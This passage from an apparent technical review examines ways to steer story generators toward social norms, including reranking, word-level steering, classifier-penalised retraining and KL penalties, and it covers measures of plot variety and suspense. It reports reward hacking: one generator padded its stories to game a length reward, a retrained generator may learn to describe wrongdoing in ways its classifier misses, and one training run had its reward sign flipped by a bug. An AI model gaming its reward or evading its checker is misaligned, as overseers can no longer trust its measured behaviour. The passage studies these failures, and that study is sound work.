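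Nobody does anything wrong in either version of Craig's story. But the researchers shade the inferior passages in their examples, and one of their reasons for shading a passage is that it has distressing consequences for the characters. By that standard, the version in which Craig loses and quits is worse. The impact score also rises when characters end up better off, whether or not they behaved well. Delphi's 13.2-point lead over the sentiment reranker on impact could therefore reflect better conduct, better luck or both.

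The distinction matters a lot for fiction, because losing a tournament is an obstacle in Cook's sense but involves no wrongdoing. A steering method that removes cheating from a darts story still leaves plenty to write about, but one that also removes defeat leaves very little that can happen to Craig.

People who write short moral stories tend to reward the good characters, so a classifier can easily mistake good fortune for good conduct. For *Moral Stories*, Emelin and colleagues also had workers write the likely consequence of each action. A classifier that read an action together with its consequence told moral from immoral actions with 98% to 99% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to workers giving the moral actions happy consequences and the immoral ones unhappy consequences, which let the classifier succeed just by recognizing a happy outcome.

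Delphi did not learn this shortcut from the consequences in *Moral Stories*, because its training entries from that dataset leave them out. One story written with Delphi suggests that it can accept sad plots. For the opening "Sandy is Louie's mother", the Delphi version has Sandy loving her son, then Louie missing her because she is gone. The sentiment version has her buying him a chocolate bar. Everyone in the Delphi version behaves well, so a good norm classifier should accept it despite the grief.

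A cleaner test would vary conduct and luck separately. Raters and Delphi could score one story in which Craig cheats and wins and another in which he plays fairly and loses. If the cheating story scored higher, the score would reflect Craig's luck more than his conduct.

### When every candidate is bad

A reranker fails when every candidate breaks a norm. If each candidate independently has probability p of breaking one, the chance that all n do is pⁿ. In the table, p is the share of each generator's continuations that the classifier of Peng and colleagues flagged, because a reranker can use only the classifier's labels. The table shows the expected results for a program that uses five candidates per sentence.

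| Generator | Candidates flagged | All five flagged | Four sentences in a row with an acceptable choice | Candidates needed to bring failures below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 35% | 0.5% | 98% | 5 |
| ROCStories | 64% | 11% | 63% | 11 |
| *Plotto* | 81% | 35% | 18% | 22 |

The fourth column is (1 − p⁵)⁴, the chance that a four-sentence continuation never runs out of acceptable candidates. For *Plotto*, more than four stories in five would run out at least once. Delphi's procedure has no minimum score, so it would then keep the least bad sentence.

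The same arithmetic shows why choosing after every sentence works much better than choosing among finished stories. At the ROCStories rate, the probability that four sentences in a row avoid norm-breaking is 0.36⁴, or 1.7%. If the program generated five complete stories, at least one would be free of norm-breaking only about 8% of the time. Choosing among five candidates for each sentence raises this to 63%, even though both methods generate 20 sentences.

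These figures assume independence, but Delphi chose among candidates from beam search, which may differ by only a word or two. "He stole the bike", "He stole a bike" and "He stole the red bike" give the program no real choice. If five candidates contain only two different ideas, the failure rate for ROCStories is 0.64², or about 41%, instead of 11%. Nucleus sampling, which Emelin and colleagues used for their ten candidates, should produce more varied sentences. However, a kind sentence early in the story may make the generator less likely to propose a crime later, so the chance of failure could fall as the story goes on.

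Generating more candidates also doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. Suppose that 64 of 100 candidates break norms and that the classifier mislabels one in ten of each kind, which is close to the error rate in Peng's check on ROCStories continuations. It would pass 6.4 of the 64 bad sentences and 32.4 of the 36 good ones. About one in six of the sentences it passed would still break a norm (6.4 / 38.8 ≈ 16%), however many candidates the generator wrote. Picking the highest score could make this worse, because a bad sentence is most likely to be chosen when the classifier badly overrates it, as Delphi does with some atrocities given a noble reason.

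When good candidates are scarce, a program can use its first choice to produce better ones. Emelin and colleagues generated ten actions and kept the best, then did the same with ten possible consequences of that action. They then generated ten new actions based on the chosen consequence. This raised the score for handling the norm as requested from 0.83 to 0.89. In one example, the norm was to keep pets on a leash, and James wanted to tire out his border collie. Plain selection produced a short daily walk with no mention of a leash. With the extra steps, James bought a leash and took the dog for a long walk on it.

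### Steering word by word

Some methods apply the classifier while the generator is in the middle of a sentence. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) introduced one such method, PPLM, which changes the generator's activations (the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a text) but not its weights. The classifier can be just a list of words, or a single layer with 100,000 times fewer weights than the generator.

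*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020), which adapts PPLM to dialogue, explains the calculation. Let X be the text so far and a the quality that the user wants, such as positive sentiment. Before each new word, PPLM works out which small changes to the stored activations would increase

log P(a | X) + log P(X)

The first term rises when the classifier gives the text a higher probability of having the desired quality a. The second rises when the unmodified generator gives the text a higher probability, which keeps it fluent. By Bayes' rule, the sum equals log P(X | a) plus a constant, so the method pushes the generator toward the text it would write if its output had to have quality a. The generator then predicts the next word from the changed activations.

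PPLM avoids the main weakness of reranking. If all five likely continuations are thefts, a reranker has to pick one of them, but PPLM can make an unlikely word more likely. PPLM suits topic and sentiment, which often show in individual words, as when a mention of a dragon and a wizard makes a story a fantasy regardless of what follows.

Peng and colleagues point out that whether a word describes good or bad behavior can depend on the rest of the sentence or on several sentences. If a story is about to say "Nina pushed the boy out of the path of the truck", a classifier given only "Nina pushed the boy" would probably label it an assault, and word-by-word steering would move the story away from the rescue. A classifier can also make the opposite mistake, because "Omar helped the old woman with her bags" looks kind until the sentence continues "and drove off with them." A reranker scores complete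 sentences, so its classifier can judge the whole sentence, but it can still miss a theft that only the next sentence reveals.

There is little evidence on how well PPLM reduces harmful text. Peng and colleagues report that it lowered GPT-2's rate of toxic language on a fixed set of prompts from about 10% to about 6%, a change that was not statistically significant. They add that such a low starting rate leaves little room for improvement. Toxic wording is also easier to spot from single words than a betrayal is.

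PPLM also needs access to the generator's activations and a classifier it can use to calculate the effect of changing them. A reranker needs only finished sentences and a score for each, so it can use a large, separate classifier such as Delphi even when the generator's inner workings are inaccessible.

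## Retraining the generator with the classifier's verdicts

Peng and colleagues used the normative classifier to retrain the generator so that it would describe less norm-breaking. The method worked best on everyday stories, where people found norm-breaking in 59% of continuations before retraining and 23% after. The drops for *Plotto* and science fiction were smaller and less certain. The method's formula is puzzling, because on one natural reading it would make norm-breaking more common.

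### The training loop

The researchers started with the smallest GPT-2, already fine-tuned on one of the story collections. The training then works like this:

1. Give the generator a prompt and have it write a sentence.
2. Have the classifier label the sentence.
3. Turn the label into a penalty and add it to the generator's loss, the number that training tries to reduce.
4. Change the generator's weights slightly to reduce the loss.
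5. After going through the prompts, start again on the same prompts with the changed generator.

The loss for a single word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the generator gave to the "ground truth" word, meaning the word that counts as correct. The loss for a sentence s, written ℓ(s), is the average of its word losses, which is also the logarithm of its perplexity. A loss of 3.0 therefore corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. The penalty is

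u(s) = ρβ(1 − C(s)) × ℓ(s), where β = 1 − 0.05i

C(s) is 1 if the classifier labels the sentence normative and 0 if it doesn't. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and i is the number of the iteration, starting from 0. A normative sentence gets no penalty. With ρ = 1 and an average word loss of 3.0, the total loss ℓ(s) + u(s) comes to:

| Iteration | Normative sentence | Non-normative sentence |
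|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 + 3.0 = 6.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 + 1.5 = 4.5 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 + 0 = 3.0 |

Most of the steering therefore happens in the early iterations, and by iteration 20 the classifier's label has no effect. After that, β would turn negative and a non-normative sentence would receive a lower loss than a normative one, so training has to stop or β has to be held at zero.

Like a reranker, this method scores finished sentences, so it avoids the main problem of word-by-word steering. But each sentence gets one label, which applies equally to all its words. If "He stole the bike" gets a penalty, the penalty applies to "the" as much as to "stole". The effect on "the" should mostly cancel out over many sentences, since "the" appears in harmless sentences just as often.

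### Does the penalty push the right way?

Peng and colleagues call their method a policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards. The "policy" is the model's rule for choosing what to do, which for a story generator means the probabilities it gives to words. The best-known version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It has the generator write a sentence, scores it with a reward r(s), and changes the weights in the direction

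r(s) × ∇ log P(s)

Here ∇ log P(s) is the direction that makes the sentence more likely. A positive reward makes the generator more likely to write the sentence again, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

Mark Riedl, one of the four researchers behind the 2020 method, had already worked on a story generator that used this update, described in *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping* (Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2018). It was meant to produce plots that end with a chosen kind of event, such as characters marrying. The researchers rewarded each event according to how close its verb tends to appear to the goal verb in existing stories. For a plot about falling in love, "meet" gets a higher reward than "leave".

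The formula of Peng and colleagues looks different. Adding the penalty to the loss gives

ℓ(s) + u(s) = [1 + ρβ(1 − C(s))] × ℓ(s)

which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss multiplied by 1 for a normative sentence and, at the start, by 2 for a non-normative one. Multiplying the ordinary loss isn't a mistake in itself. In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025), the update is algebraically the same as ordinary fine-tuning on examples weighted by their reward, and the researchers implemented it by modifying a standard fine-tuning program. There, though, the better examples get the larger weights. Here, the worse ones do.

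The effect of this depends on the ground truth word. In ordinary fine-tuning, that is the next word of a text that a person wrote. But the classifier labels a sentence that the generator wrote, and Peng and colleagues don't say what the ground truth is in that case.

Suppose it is the generator's own word. Reducing the loss then makes the generator more likely to repeat the sentence, and the penalty doubles this effect for norm-breaking sentences. A generator with only two possible sentences shows where that leads. It writes "Maya kept the cash" with probability p and "Maya returned the wallet" otherwise, and a single adjustable number, the log-odds of keeping the cash, controls p. If training weights the two sentences by w_kept and w_returned, the average change in that number is proportional to

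p(1 − p) × (w_kept − w_returned)

Only the difference between the weights matters. With p = 0.6, different schemes give these results:

| Scheme | w_returned | w_kept | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 for good sentences, 0 for bad | 1 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Reward 1 for good sentences, −1 for bad | 1 | −1 | −0.48 |
| The 2020 formula at iteration 0, on the generator's own words | 1 | 2 | +0.24 |
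| The 2020 formula at iteration 20, on the generator's own words | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On this reading, the formula would train the generator to make Maya steal. The same holds for generators with many possible sentences. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) explains that subtracting a fixed amount from every reward for a given prompt leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the current model writes the samples. Weights of 1 and 2 therefore have the same average effect as weights of 0 and 1, which reward only the norm-breaking sentences. Norm-breaking fell in all three collections, so the program probably didn't work this way.

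Suppose instead that the ground truth is what a human author wrote after the same prompt. If the generator has Maya keep the cash, the training takes a step twice as large toward the author's version. This helps when the author's characters behave better than the generator's, but in *Plotto* they often don't. Roughly 74% of the plot points that Frazier and colleagues used in their test seem to break norms, about the same as the 73% that people found in the generator's continuations before the training. Imitating the book more closely should have left that rate about the same, but it fell to 53%. The sample was small, so this is at best weak evidence against the supposition.

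Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the program did something the formula leaves out, such as reversing the direction of the update for non-normative sentences. That would fit the abstract, which says that the classifier produces "reward and punishment values". The code would show whether this is right, but the conference's publication record for Peng and colleagues lists only a dataset. The results don't depend on this explanation, because people labeled the generated sentences. But anyone who wants to reuse the method should first check on a small example whether the penalty makes non-normative sentences more or less likely.

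### What a standard update would do

The simplest standard method gives each sentence a reward of 1 if the classifier accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, shows that REINFORCE then updates the weights in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted sentences alone. Rejected sentences contribute nothing directly to the update, and become less likely only because the probabilities of all possible sentences must add up to 1.

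The method is closely related to reranking. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes rejection sampling as a process in which a model writes several responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the best, and the first model trains on that choice. Rejection sampling generates the extra candidates during training, whereas a reranker generates them every time someone requests a story.

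Such training counts as a policy gradient only if the samples come from the current model. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) analyzes a procedure that draws a large set of samples from a model and then takes one or more training steps on it. The procedure is REINFORCE if it takes one step per set, but any further steps use sentences from an earlier version of the model. Peng and colleagues' loop reuses the same prompts, but the updated generator writes new sentences for them.

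Reinforcement learning can also work poorly when rewards are too rare. Tambwekar and colleagues found that their generator reached the chosen ending in about 38% of stories before reinforcement learning, but only about 20% after training with the reward alone. The rate rose to about 94% when the program also forced each new verb to come from a group one step closer to the goal. They explain that without this restriction, the generator rarely produced the verbs that earned a high reward. A *Plotto* generator trained only on accepted sentences could have a milder version of this problem, since the classifier initially accepts fewer than one in five.

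### How much norm-breaking the training removed

People labeled continuations from each generator before and after the classifier-guided training:

| Collection | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 58.5% | 22.6% | 35.9 | 61% |
| *Plotto* | 72.9% | 53.1% | 19.8 | 27% |
| Science fiction | 26.6% | 18.3% | 8.3 | 31% |

The ROCStories result is the most convincing. Each rate comes from about 50 sentences, which gives a 95% range of roughly 18 to 54 points for the true drop. The *Plotto* samples were about as small, and their range is about 1 to 38 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. For science fiction, it would take around 190 sentences from each generator to distinguish a drop of 8.3 points from chance. These ranges account only for which sentences people happened to see, and results could also differ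 between runs of the same training.

Even after training, more than half of the *Plotto* continuations broke norms. This is disappointing, but less surprising given that the book devotes whole subgroups of its plots to transgression and revenge. Characters in ROCStories have plenty of other things to do, so the generator could move away from wrongdoing without leaving the style of the collection.

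Retraining that only partly succeeds can still be useful if the retrained generator is combined with a reranker. With five independent candidates and a classifier that makes no mistakes, all five would be unacceptable about 21% of the time for the original *Plotto* generator and about 4% of the time (0.531⁵) for the retrained one. Reducing the rate of bad sentences by a quarter would thus cut the reranker's failures by four-fifths.

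Perplexity hardly changed in these three experiments, which suggests that the training didn't severely damage the generator's ability to model language. But perplexity is a crude check, because it can stay almost the same even when what characters do changes a lot. If a generator becomes half as likely to write a certain 20-word sentence, its average loss on that sentence rises by only log(2)/20, or 0.035, and its perplexity by 3.5%.

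### The classifier saw a bigger improvement than people did

For science fiction, the classifier's count of non-normative continuations fell by 55%, from about 35% to about 16%. The people's count fell by only 31%. Classifiers make mistakes, but constant error rates can't explain this gap. Let h be the true share of norm-breaking sentences, a the share of those that the classifier flags, and b the share of harmless sentences that it wrongly flags. The share it flags overall is

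ah + b(1 − h)

If a and b stay the same while h falls, the share the classifier flags changes by (a − b) times the change in h. Since a − b can't exceed 1, that share shouldn't fall by more points than h. But it fell by about 19 points, while the share people flagged fell by 8.

Some of the remaining 11-point gap may be noise in the people's sample. The rest must come from fewer false alarms, more missed violations, or both. Fewer false alarms would mean that the generator wrote fewer harmless sentences that the classifier flags. Before training, the classifier flagged about 8 points more than people did, so there were many such sentences to lose. One example might be "The crew fires its lasers at an empty moon." A generator that avoids such sentences scores better with the classifier, but its stories lose harmless events and contain no less wrongdoing.

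More missed violations would mean that the generator learned to describe wrongdoing in ways that the classifier accepts. For example, a classifier might miss "He smiled and left his friend on the airless planet" because it contains no violent word. After training, people counted slightly more violations than the classifier did, whereas before training they had counted fewer, so the classifier was probably missing at least a few. Training makes this more likely than reranking does, because it repeatedly rewards whatever the classifier overlooks.

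A table of the four possible outcomes (flagged or not, norm-breaking or not) for the same sentences before and after training would show which explanation is right. The difference matters a lot for fiction, because story material is lost under one explanation, while harmful content goes undetected under the other.

An experiment at OpenAI gives another reason not to evaluate a retrained generator with the same classifier that trained it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people read excerpts from books and choose the most positive and happy of four continuations. They trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices and used it to retrain a larger GPT-2. They also retrained a GPT-2 with a ready-made sentiment classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. For 77% of the excerpts, people preferred the continuations from the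 generator trained on human choices. A classifier trained on product reviews can evidently reward the wrong things in fiction, and one trained on a children's comic might do so too.

### Sentiment and toxicity

To see whether the method works beyond social norms, Peng and colleagues also ran it with sentiment and with toxic language as the target. The loop works the same way whatever C(s) measures, so the same penalty can discourage sad sentences or insults. Perplexity rose in the toxicity run but stayed steady in the others.

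The rise in perplexity could mean that the generator's language got worse. Toxicity often shows in particular words, and a training method that penalizes the whole sentence may also discourage the ordinary words around them. But the rise could also come partly from the training working as intended. If the text used to measure perplexity contains insults, a generator trained to avoid insults will assign that text a lower probability, which raises perplexity. Measuring perplexity separately on toxic and harmless test sentences would distinguish these explanations, because only a rise on the harmless sentences would count against the method.

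### Limits that Peng and colleagues acknowledge

The classifier classifies each sentence without its surrounding context. In reranking, a resulting error affects only one choice, but training on such errors can make the generator repeat them.

Neutral text also counts as a success, and the penalty doesn't favor kind text over it, so the 77% of ROCStories continuations that passed after training could describe kind acts or neutral ones such as jogging. The rule in the Delphi experiment, by contrast, preferred a clearly kind sentence to a neutral one. Treating the two alike is arguably better for fiction because it leaves room for morally neutral events, but it also means that a drop in norm-breaking doesn't show that characters treat one another any better.

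Finally, anyone can reverse the penalty and train a generator to break norms. Something like this happened by accident at OpenAI, when Ziegler and colleagues revised their code and introduced an error that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce nonsense, but the error also flipped the sign of the term that keeps the text natural, so the generator stayed fluent while it was trained toward the lowest ratings. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the generator soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a training run that is going wrong.

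### Keeping the generator close to the original

The term that Ziegler and colleagues used to keep the text natural has since become a usual part of this kind of training. It subtracts from the reward a charge for moving away from the original generator:

r(s) − k × log( P_new(s) / P_old(s) )

The penalty is high when the retrained generator is much more likely than the original to write a sentence. It is based on the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The average of this logarithm over many sentences from the retrained generator estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Without this penalty, a generator that Ziegler's group trained to sound positive wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The loss that Peng and colleagues give has no such penalty.

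The best possible generator under this rule has a simple form:

P_new(s) is proportional to P_old(s) × exp( r(s) / k )

Suppose the original generator breaks norms in 58.5% of its sentences, as the ROCStories one did, and a perfect classifier gives a reward of 1 to normative sentences and 0 to the rest. The share of norm-breaking sentences then falls to 34% with k = 1 and to 16% with k = 0.5. All normative sentences become more likely by the same factor, so in theory a yes-or-no label can reduce wrongdoing without making tense but harmless sentences rarer relative to bland ones.

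Actual training only approximates the theoretical best. Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap between their generators and it after two million practice continuations, though longer training largely closed the gap. The formula also gives the same boost to every sentence that the classifier wrongly accepts.

### Training story generators in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning for stories has continued, but mostly with other goals. *Goal-Directed Story Generation* steered plots toward a chosen event using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method Ziegler's group had used. PPO is a policy gradient method that limits how much a single update can change the model. *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* replaced the fixed label with criticism in plain language. Its reward model learned to match stories with the critiques people had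 written about them. This kind of reward could in principle capture a request like "less cruelty, but keep the quarrel", which a normative classifier can't represent.

A recent experiment used a generator of about the same size as that of Peng and colleagues. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, gave a small GPT-2 the same fairy-tale opening about 331,000 times. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted as a teacher and rated each story from 0 to 3 on readability, coherence and creativity. The researchers trained the generator with PPO, using the reward

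R = (1/1.4) × [ (sum of the three ratings)/9 + 0.4 × (length/100) ] + a KL term

Length is measured in tokens, up to a maximum of 100. A story with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 and a length of 80 receives a reward of (0.556 + 0.32)/1.4, or about 0.63, before the KL term. A story that fills all 100 tokens with rubbish and gets three zeros still receives 0.29.

The weakest generator, trained on only 20 million words before the reinforcement learning, exploited this by writing longer stories that the teacher still rated at almost zero. The generator trained on the most text, 900 million words, got the highest ratings and wrote the shortest stories. Generators in between improved the most. One trained on 90 million words got better ratings after reinforcement learning than one trained on 500 million words without it. However, these ratings come from the same teacher that supplied the reward, and Mayer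 Martins and colleagues say that human ratings would strengthen the result.

Training models to write children's stories comes closer to the purpose of the norm classifiers. In *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter models on 2,580 stories written by larger models. In one version, they weighted each story's loss by a reward, so that better stories counted more. The reward was the average of five automatic scores, one of which measures toxicity. This isn't strictly a policy gradient, because other models had written the stories.

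The weighting is a weak defense against harmful content. If a story scores 0.8 on each of the other four measures, its weight is 0.84 with no toxicity and 0.64 with the maximum toxicity, so the model still learns to imitate a highly toxic story, only slightly less than a non-toxic one. There was also little toxicity to remove. Average toxicity scores were between 0.00 and 0.06 without the weighting and between 0.01 and 0.02 with it. They fell for one model, rose for another and stayed level for the third.

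The few stories with high toxicity scores contained phrases such as "you're too fat" and "the pig can gag", or had unfriendly characters such as rats. It is reasonable to keep insults about weight away from small children, but many children's stories need a villain, such as an unfriendly rat. Shen and colleagues warn that they evaluated the stories with the same scores that made up the reward, so the models may have learned to raise those scores without writing better stories for children.

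Other recent work trains the reward model more carefully. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports that a reward model that reasons about a story before judging it matches human judgments of creativity 68% of the time. If the judgments are choices between two stories, guessing would match people half the time, and this model is wrong about nearly one pair in three. Even so, reinforcement learning with this reward produced stories that beat those of strong general-purpose models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in overall quality. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of reward models for stories, contrasts writing with mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer and return a reliable reward, which is not possible for a story.

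The recent rewards for readability, coherence and creativity measure the quality of the writing, and those for toxicity mostly measure wording. None of them measures whether the characters behave well. A developer could add a normative classifier's score to any of these rewards, with a KL term to limit the damage and human readers to check the outcome. The 2020 experiments remain the most direct evidence of how such a score affects a story generator, but they used a very small model and three collections, two of which had about fifty sentences on each side of the comparison.

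## What steering does to the quality and variety of stories

Steering with a norm classifier could make stories duller or more alike, but the two founding experiments barely tested for this. Peng and colleagues counted norm-breaking sentences and checked perplexity, and the Delphi experiment in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* rated language with a single average score. Neither measured plot variety, suspense or character. Researchers have since built measures of variety and suspense, and they find that current models write stories that are more alike and more predictable than human ones. But these models were trained generally, without a norm classifier, so the findings provide little direct evidence about steering.

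### How plots can narrow while perplexity stays flat

Perplexity averages over every word of a text, and only a few of those words decide the plot. Suppose a generator writes 20-word sentences with four equally common plot turns: someone helps, follows a routine, steals or betrays a friend. Retraining cuts theft and betrayal from 25% to 1% each and raises help and routine to 49% each. We then measure perplexity on human stories in which all four turns are still equally common:

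- a theft or betrayal is 25 times less likely than before, which costs log₂(25) = 4.64 bits
- help or routine is 1.96 times as likely, which saves 0.97 bits
- the average cost is (4.64 − 0.97)/2 = 1.84 bits per sentence, or 0.092 bits per word
- perplexity rises by a factor of 2^0.092, or 6.6%

Changes in perplexity in the 2020 retraining experiments ranged from a 5.7% fall for *Plotto* to a 2.7% rise for science fiction. Many people would call that steady, even though crime has almost vanished from the generator's stories.

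Rewording a story can change its perplexity more than that. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had a model paraphrase ten human-written stories without changing their plots, and perplexity fell by 15%.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Entropy measures variety directly. If turn i occurs with probability pᵢ, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A generator that chooses among four equally common turns has 2 bits of entropy, and one that chooses between two has 1 bit. The table shows how different kinds of steering would affect the four-turn generator.

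| Steering | Help | Routine | Theft | Betrayal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 bits |
| Perfect filter | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Filter that errs at random 20% of the time | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 1.72 |
| Filter that errs 20% of the time, always on help | 17% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Kindest of five candidates | 76% | 21% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.96 |

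The perfect filter halves the entropy only because it removes theft and betrayal, as the user wanted. A filter with random errors, which accepts 80% of the harmless turns and 20% of the crimes, keeps more variety only because it lets some crimes through. Total entropy is therefore a poor guide to whether steering has damaged the stories. The entropy among the acceptable turns alone is a better guide, and it is 1 bit with either filter.

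The classifier in the fourth row is more worrying. It is also right 80% of the time, but all its mistakes are scenes of help that it wrongly rejects, perhaps because rescues often involve pushing people and breaking down doors. It removes every crime, but also most of the rescues. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can therefore harm a story to very different degrees.

The last row assumes a perfect scorer that ranks help above routine, as Delphi's rule tends to, so the program picks help whenever any of the five candidates contains it. The resulting stories vary slightly less than those from the perfect filter, even though a few crimes get through.

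Retraining can narrow the output further. A filter that accepts help and routine equally leaves their proportions unchanged. A generator in reinforcement learning, however, writes its own training examples, so the turn it already favors earns more rewards and gains ground faster. With one adjustable number for each turn, the average REINFORCE update to that number is proportional to

pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

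where rᵢ is the turn's reward and r̄ the average reward. Suppose the generator starts with 30% help, 20% routine and 25% each of theft and betrayal, and the reward is 1 for the harmless turns and 0 for the crimes. By the time many small updates have reduced the crimes to a combined 1%, help has grown to about 91% and routine has shrunk to about 8%. A perfect filter would have left them at 60% and 40%. The classifier never preferred help to routine, but the training turned a small lead into near-total dominance.

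A KL term, which penalizes moving away from the original generator, would counteract this. Real generators also share weights between sentences, so the effect could be weaker or stronger than in this example.

### The helpful policeman

In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first part of the story 100 times, and none of its continuations resembled this ending. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 continuations and the second right in 18, and in others he walks with the man. Sixteen continuations use a bakery as a landmark.

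Each of these continuations is reasonable on its own, and the repetition shows only when they are read side by side. The repetition also favors following social norms. Kafka's policeman breaks a norm by refusing to help, while GPT-4's policemen are polite and useful, even though no norm classifier was steering GPT-4.

To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues divide a story into segments and cut it off at several points. At each cut, a model writes 20 new continuations, and GPT-4 checks how many contain a plot element like the one in a given later segment. If pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from cut j that repeat segment i, the segment's score is

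SGᵢ = Σ λʲ × (−log pᵢⱼ) / Σ λʲ, with λ = 0.9

Both sums run over the cuts before the segment. Earlier cuts carry more weight because an element is especially predictable if a model repeats it after seeing only the opening. If the third segment recurs in half of the continuations from the first cut and three-quarters of those from the second, it scores about 0.5. In a published example, the most unusual segments score 13.82.

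On 100 stories, human writing scored significantly higher than GPT-4's and Llama 3's. Using GPT-4's continuations to score Llama 3's stories raised their scores by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, while human writers scored more than 6 points above Llama 3. The two models therefore repeat each other's plots as well as their own. The scores also correlated with how surprising four readers found each segment (0.55).

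But this comparison favors the human stories, because it measures how far a plot is from what models write. A plot that thousands of people would think of could still score high. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) also compared human stories with one another. They used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with stories by forum members and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. For each reference story, an automatic method chose which of two other stories on the same prompt had the more similar narrative. The method agreed with human judges 82% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 86%.

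When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, the method chose it 80% to 90% of the time for almost all the larger models. When the reference and one candidate were both written by people, it chose the human candidate 30.8% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write something like an average human story, which can resemble many individual stories without reflecting how much those stories vary.

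### Fewer stories end badly

Researchers can also track how a character's fortunes rise and fall. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared film synopses from Wikipedia with synopses that GPT-4 wrote from the same genres and altered versions of the openings. Trained annotators sorted 440 of the synopses into seven types of story arc.

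Stories in which the main character's fortunes steadily fall made up 14.6% of the human synopses but 1.3% of GPT-4's. Stories with a fall, a recovery and a second fall made up 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's, while steady rises made up 4.4% and 13.0%. In more than half of GPT-4's stories, a character who starts out well gets into trouble and finds a way out. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than human writers did. Tian and colleagues observed informally that it treated both briefly and resolved them quickly.

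These arcs track how well things go for the characters, not how the characters behave, so happy endings alone are weak evidence about norm steering. They are better evidence about the effects of rewarding pleasantness in training. A classifier may reward pleasantness by mistake if it scores good luck as good behavior.

### Can you guess the ending?

Happy endings can still be suspenseful if the reader doesn't see them coming. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured narrative tension by how hard it is to predict a story's ending. Their method, called 100-Endings, works like this:

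1. Stop after a sentence and give the story so far to Qwen3-32B, an open model.
2. Have it predict the ending 100 separate times.
3. Have a smaller model judge whether each prediction matches the rest of the story.
4. Record the share of predictions that fail, called the no-rate.
5. Repeat at sentence ends between 10% and 99% of the way through, skipping very short sentences, and average the results.

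If 85 of the 100 predictions fail, the no-rate is 0.85. Sui and colleagues also averaged the no-rate over the last fifth of each story. For each local peak in the no-rate, they calculated how much of it remained at the lowest of the next ten points.

The method was applied to 261 *New Yorker* stories, two collections of amateur fiction, and 320 stories by the ten top-ranked models on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark. The benchmark uses another model to score each story out of 100 on 22 criteria.

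| | Benchmark score | Average no-rate | No-rate in last fifth | Peak retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 78.6 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, workshop) | 60.9 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| StoryStar (amateur, open website) | 45.8 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
| Top ten models | 81.9 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

The benchmark's judge scored the models' stories above professional fiction, but they had the lowest tension of the four groups, lower even than the amateur stories. The gap was widest near the end of the stories, where about four in five predictions matched the models' stories, compared with only two in five for the *New Yorker* stories. None of the benchmark's 22 criteria measures tension directly. On the eight most closely related to it, such as emotional engagement, the models still scored higher (80.8 to 78.4).

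Tension may be low partly because models write similar stories, so a Qwen model can easily guess how another model's story ends. Sui and colleagues call their judging standard strict, but their printed instructions allow a prediction to count as correct if its emotional arc matches. If models usually write and predict happy endings, many predictions could match for that reason alone.

In a small human check, five expert readers rated the tension of six generated stories, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.657 with the no-rate. With only six stories, a correlation that large could easily be due to chance. Unpredictability alone also doesn't make a story good, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, since an incoherent story is hard to predict too. But the gap in the last fifth is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

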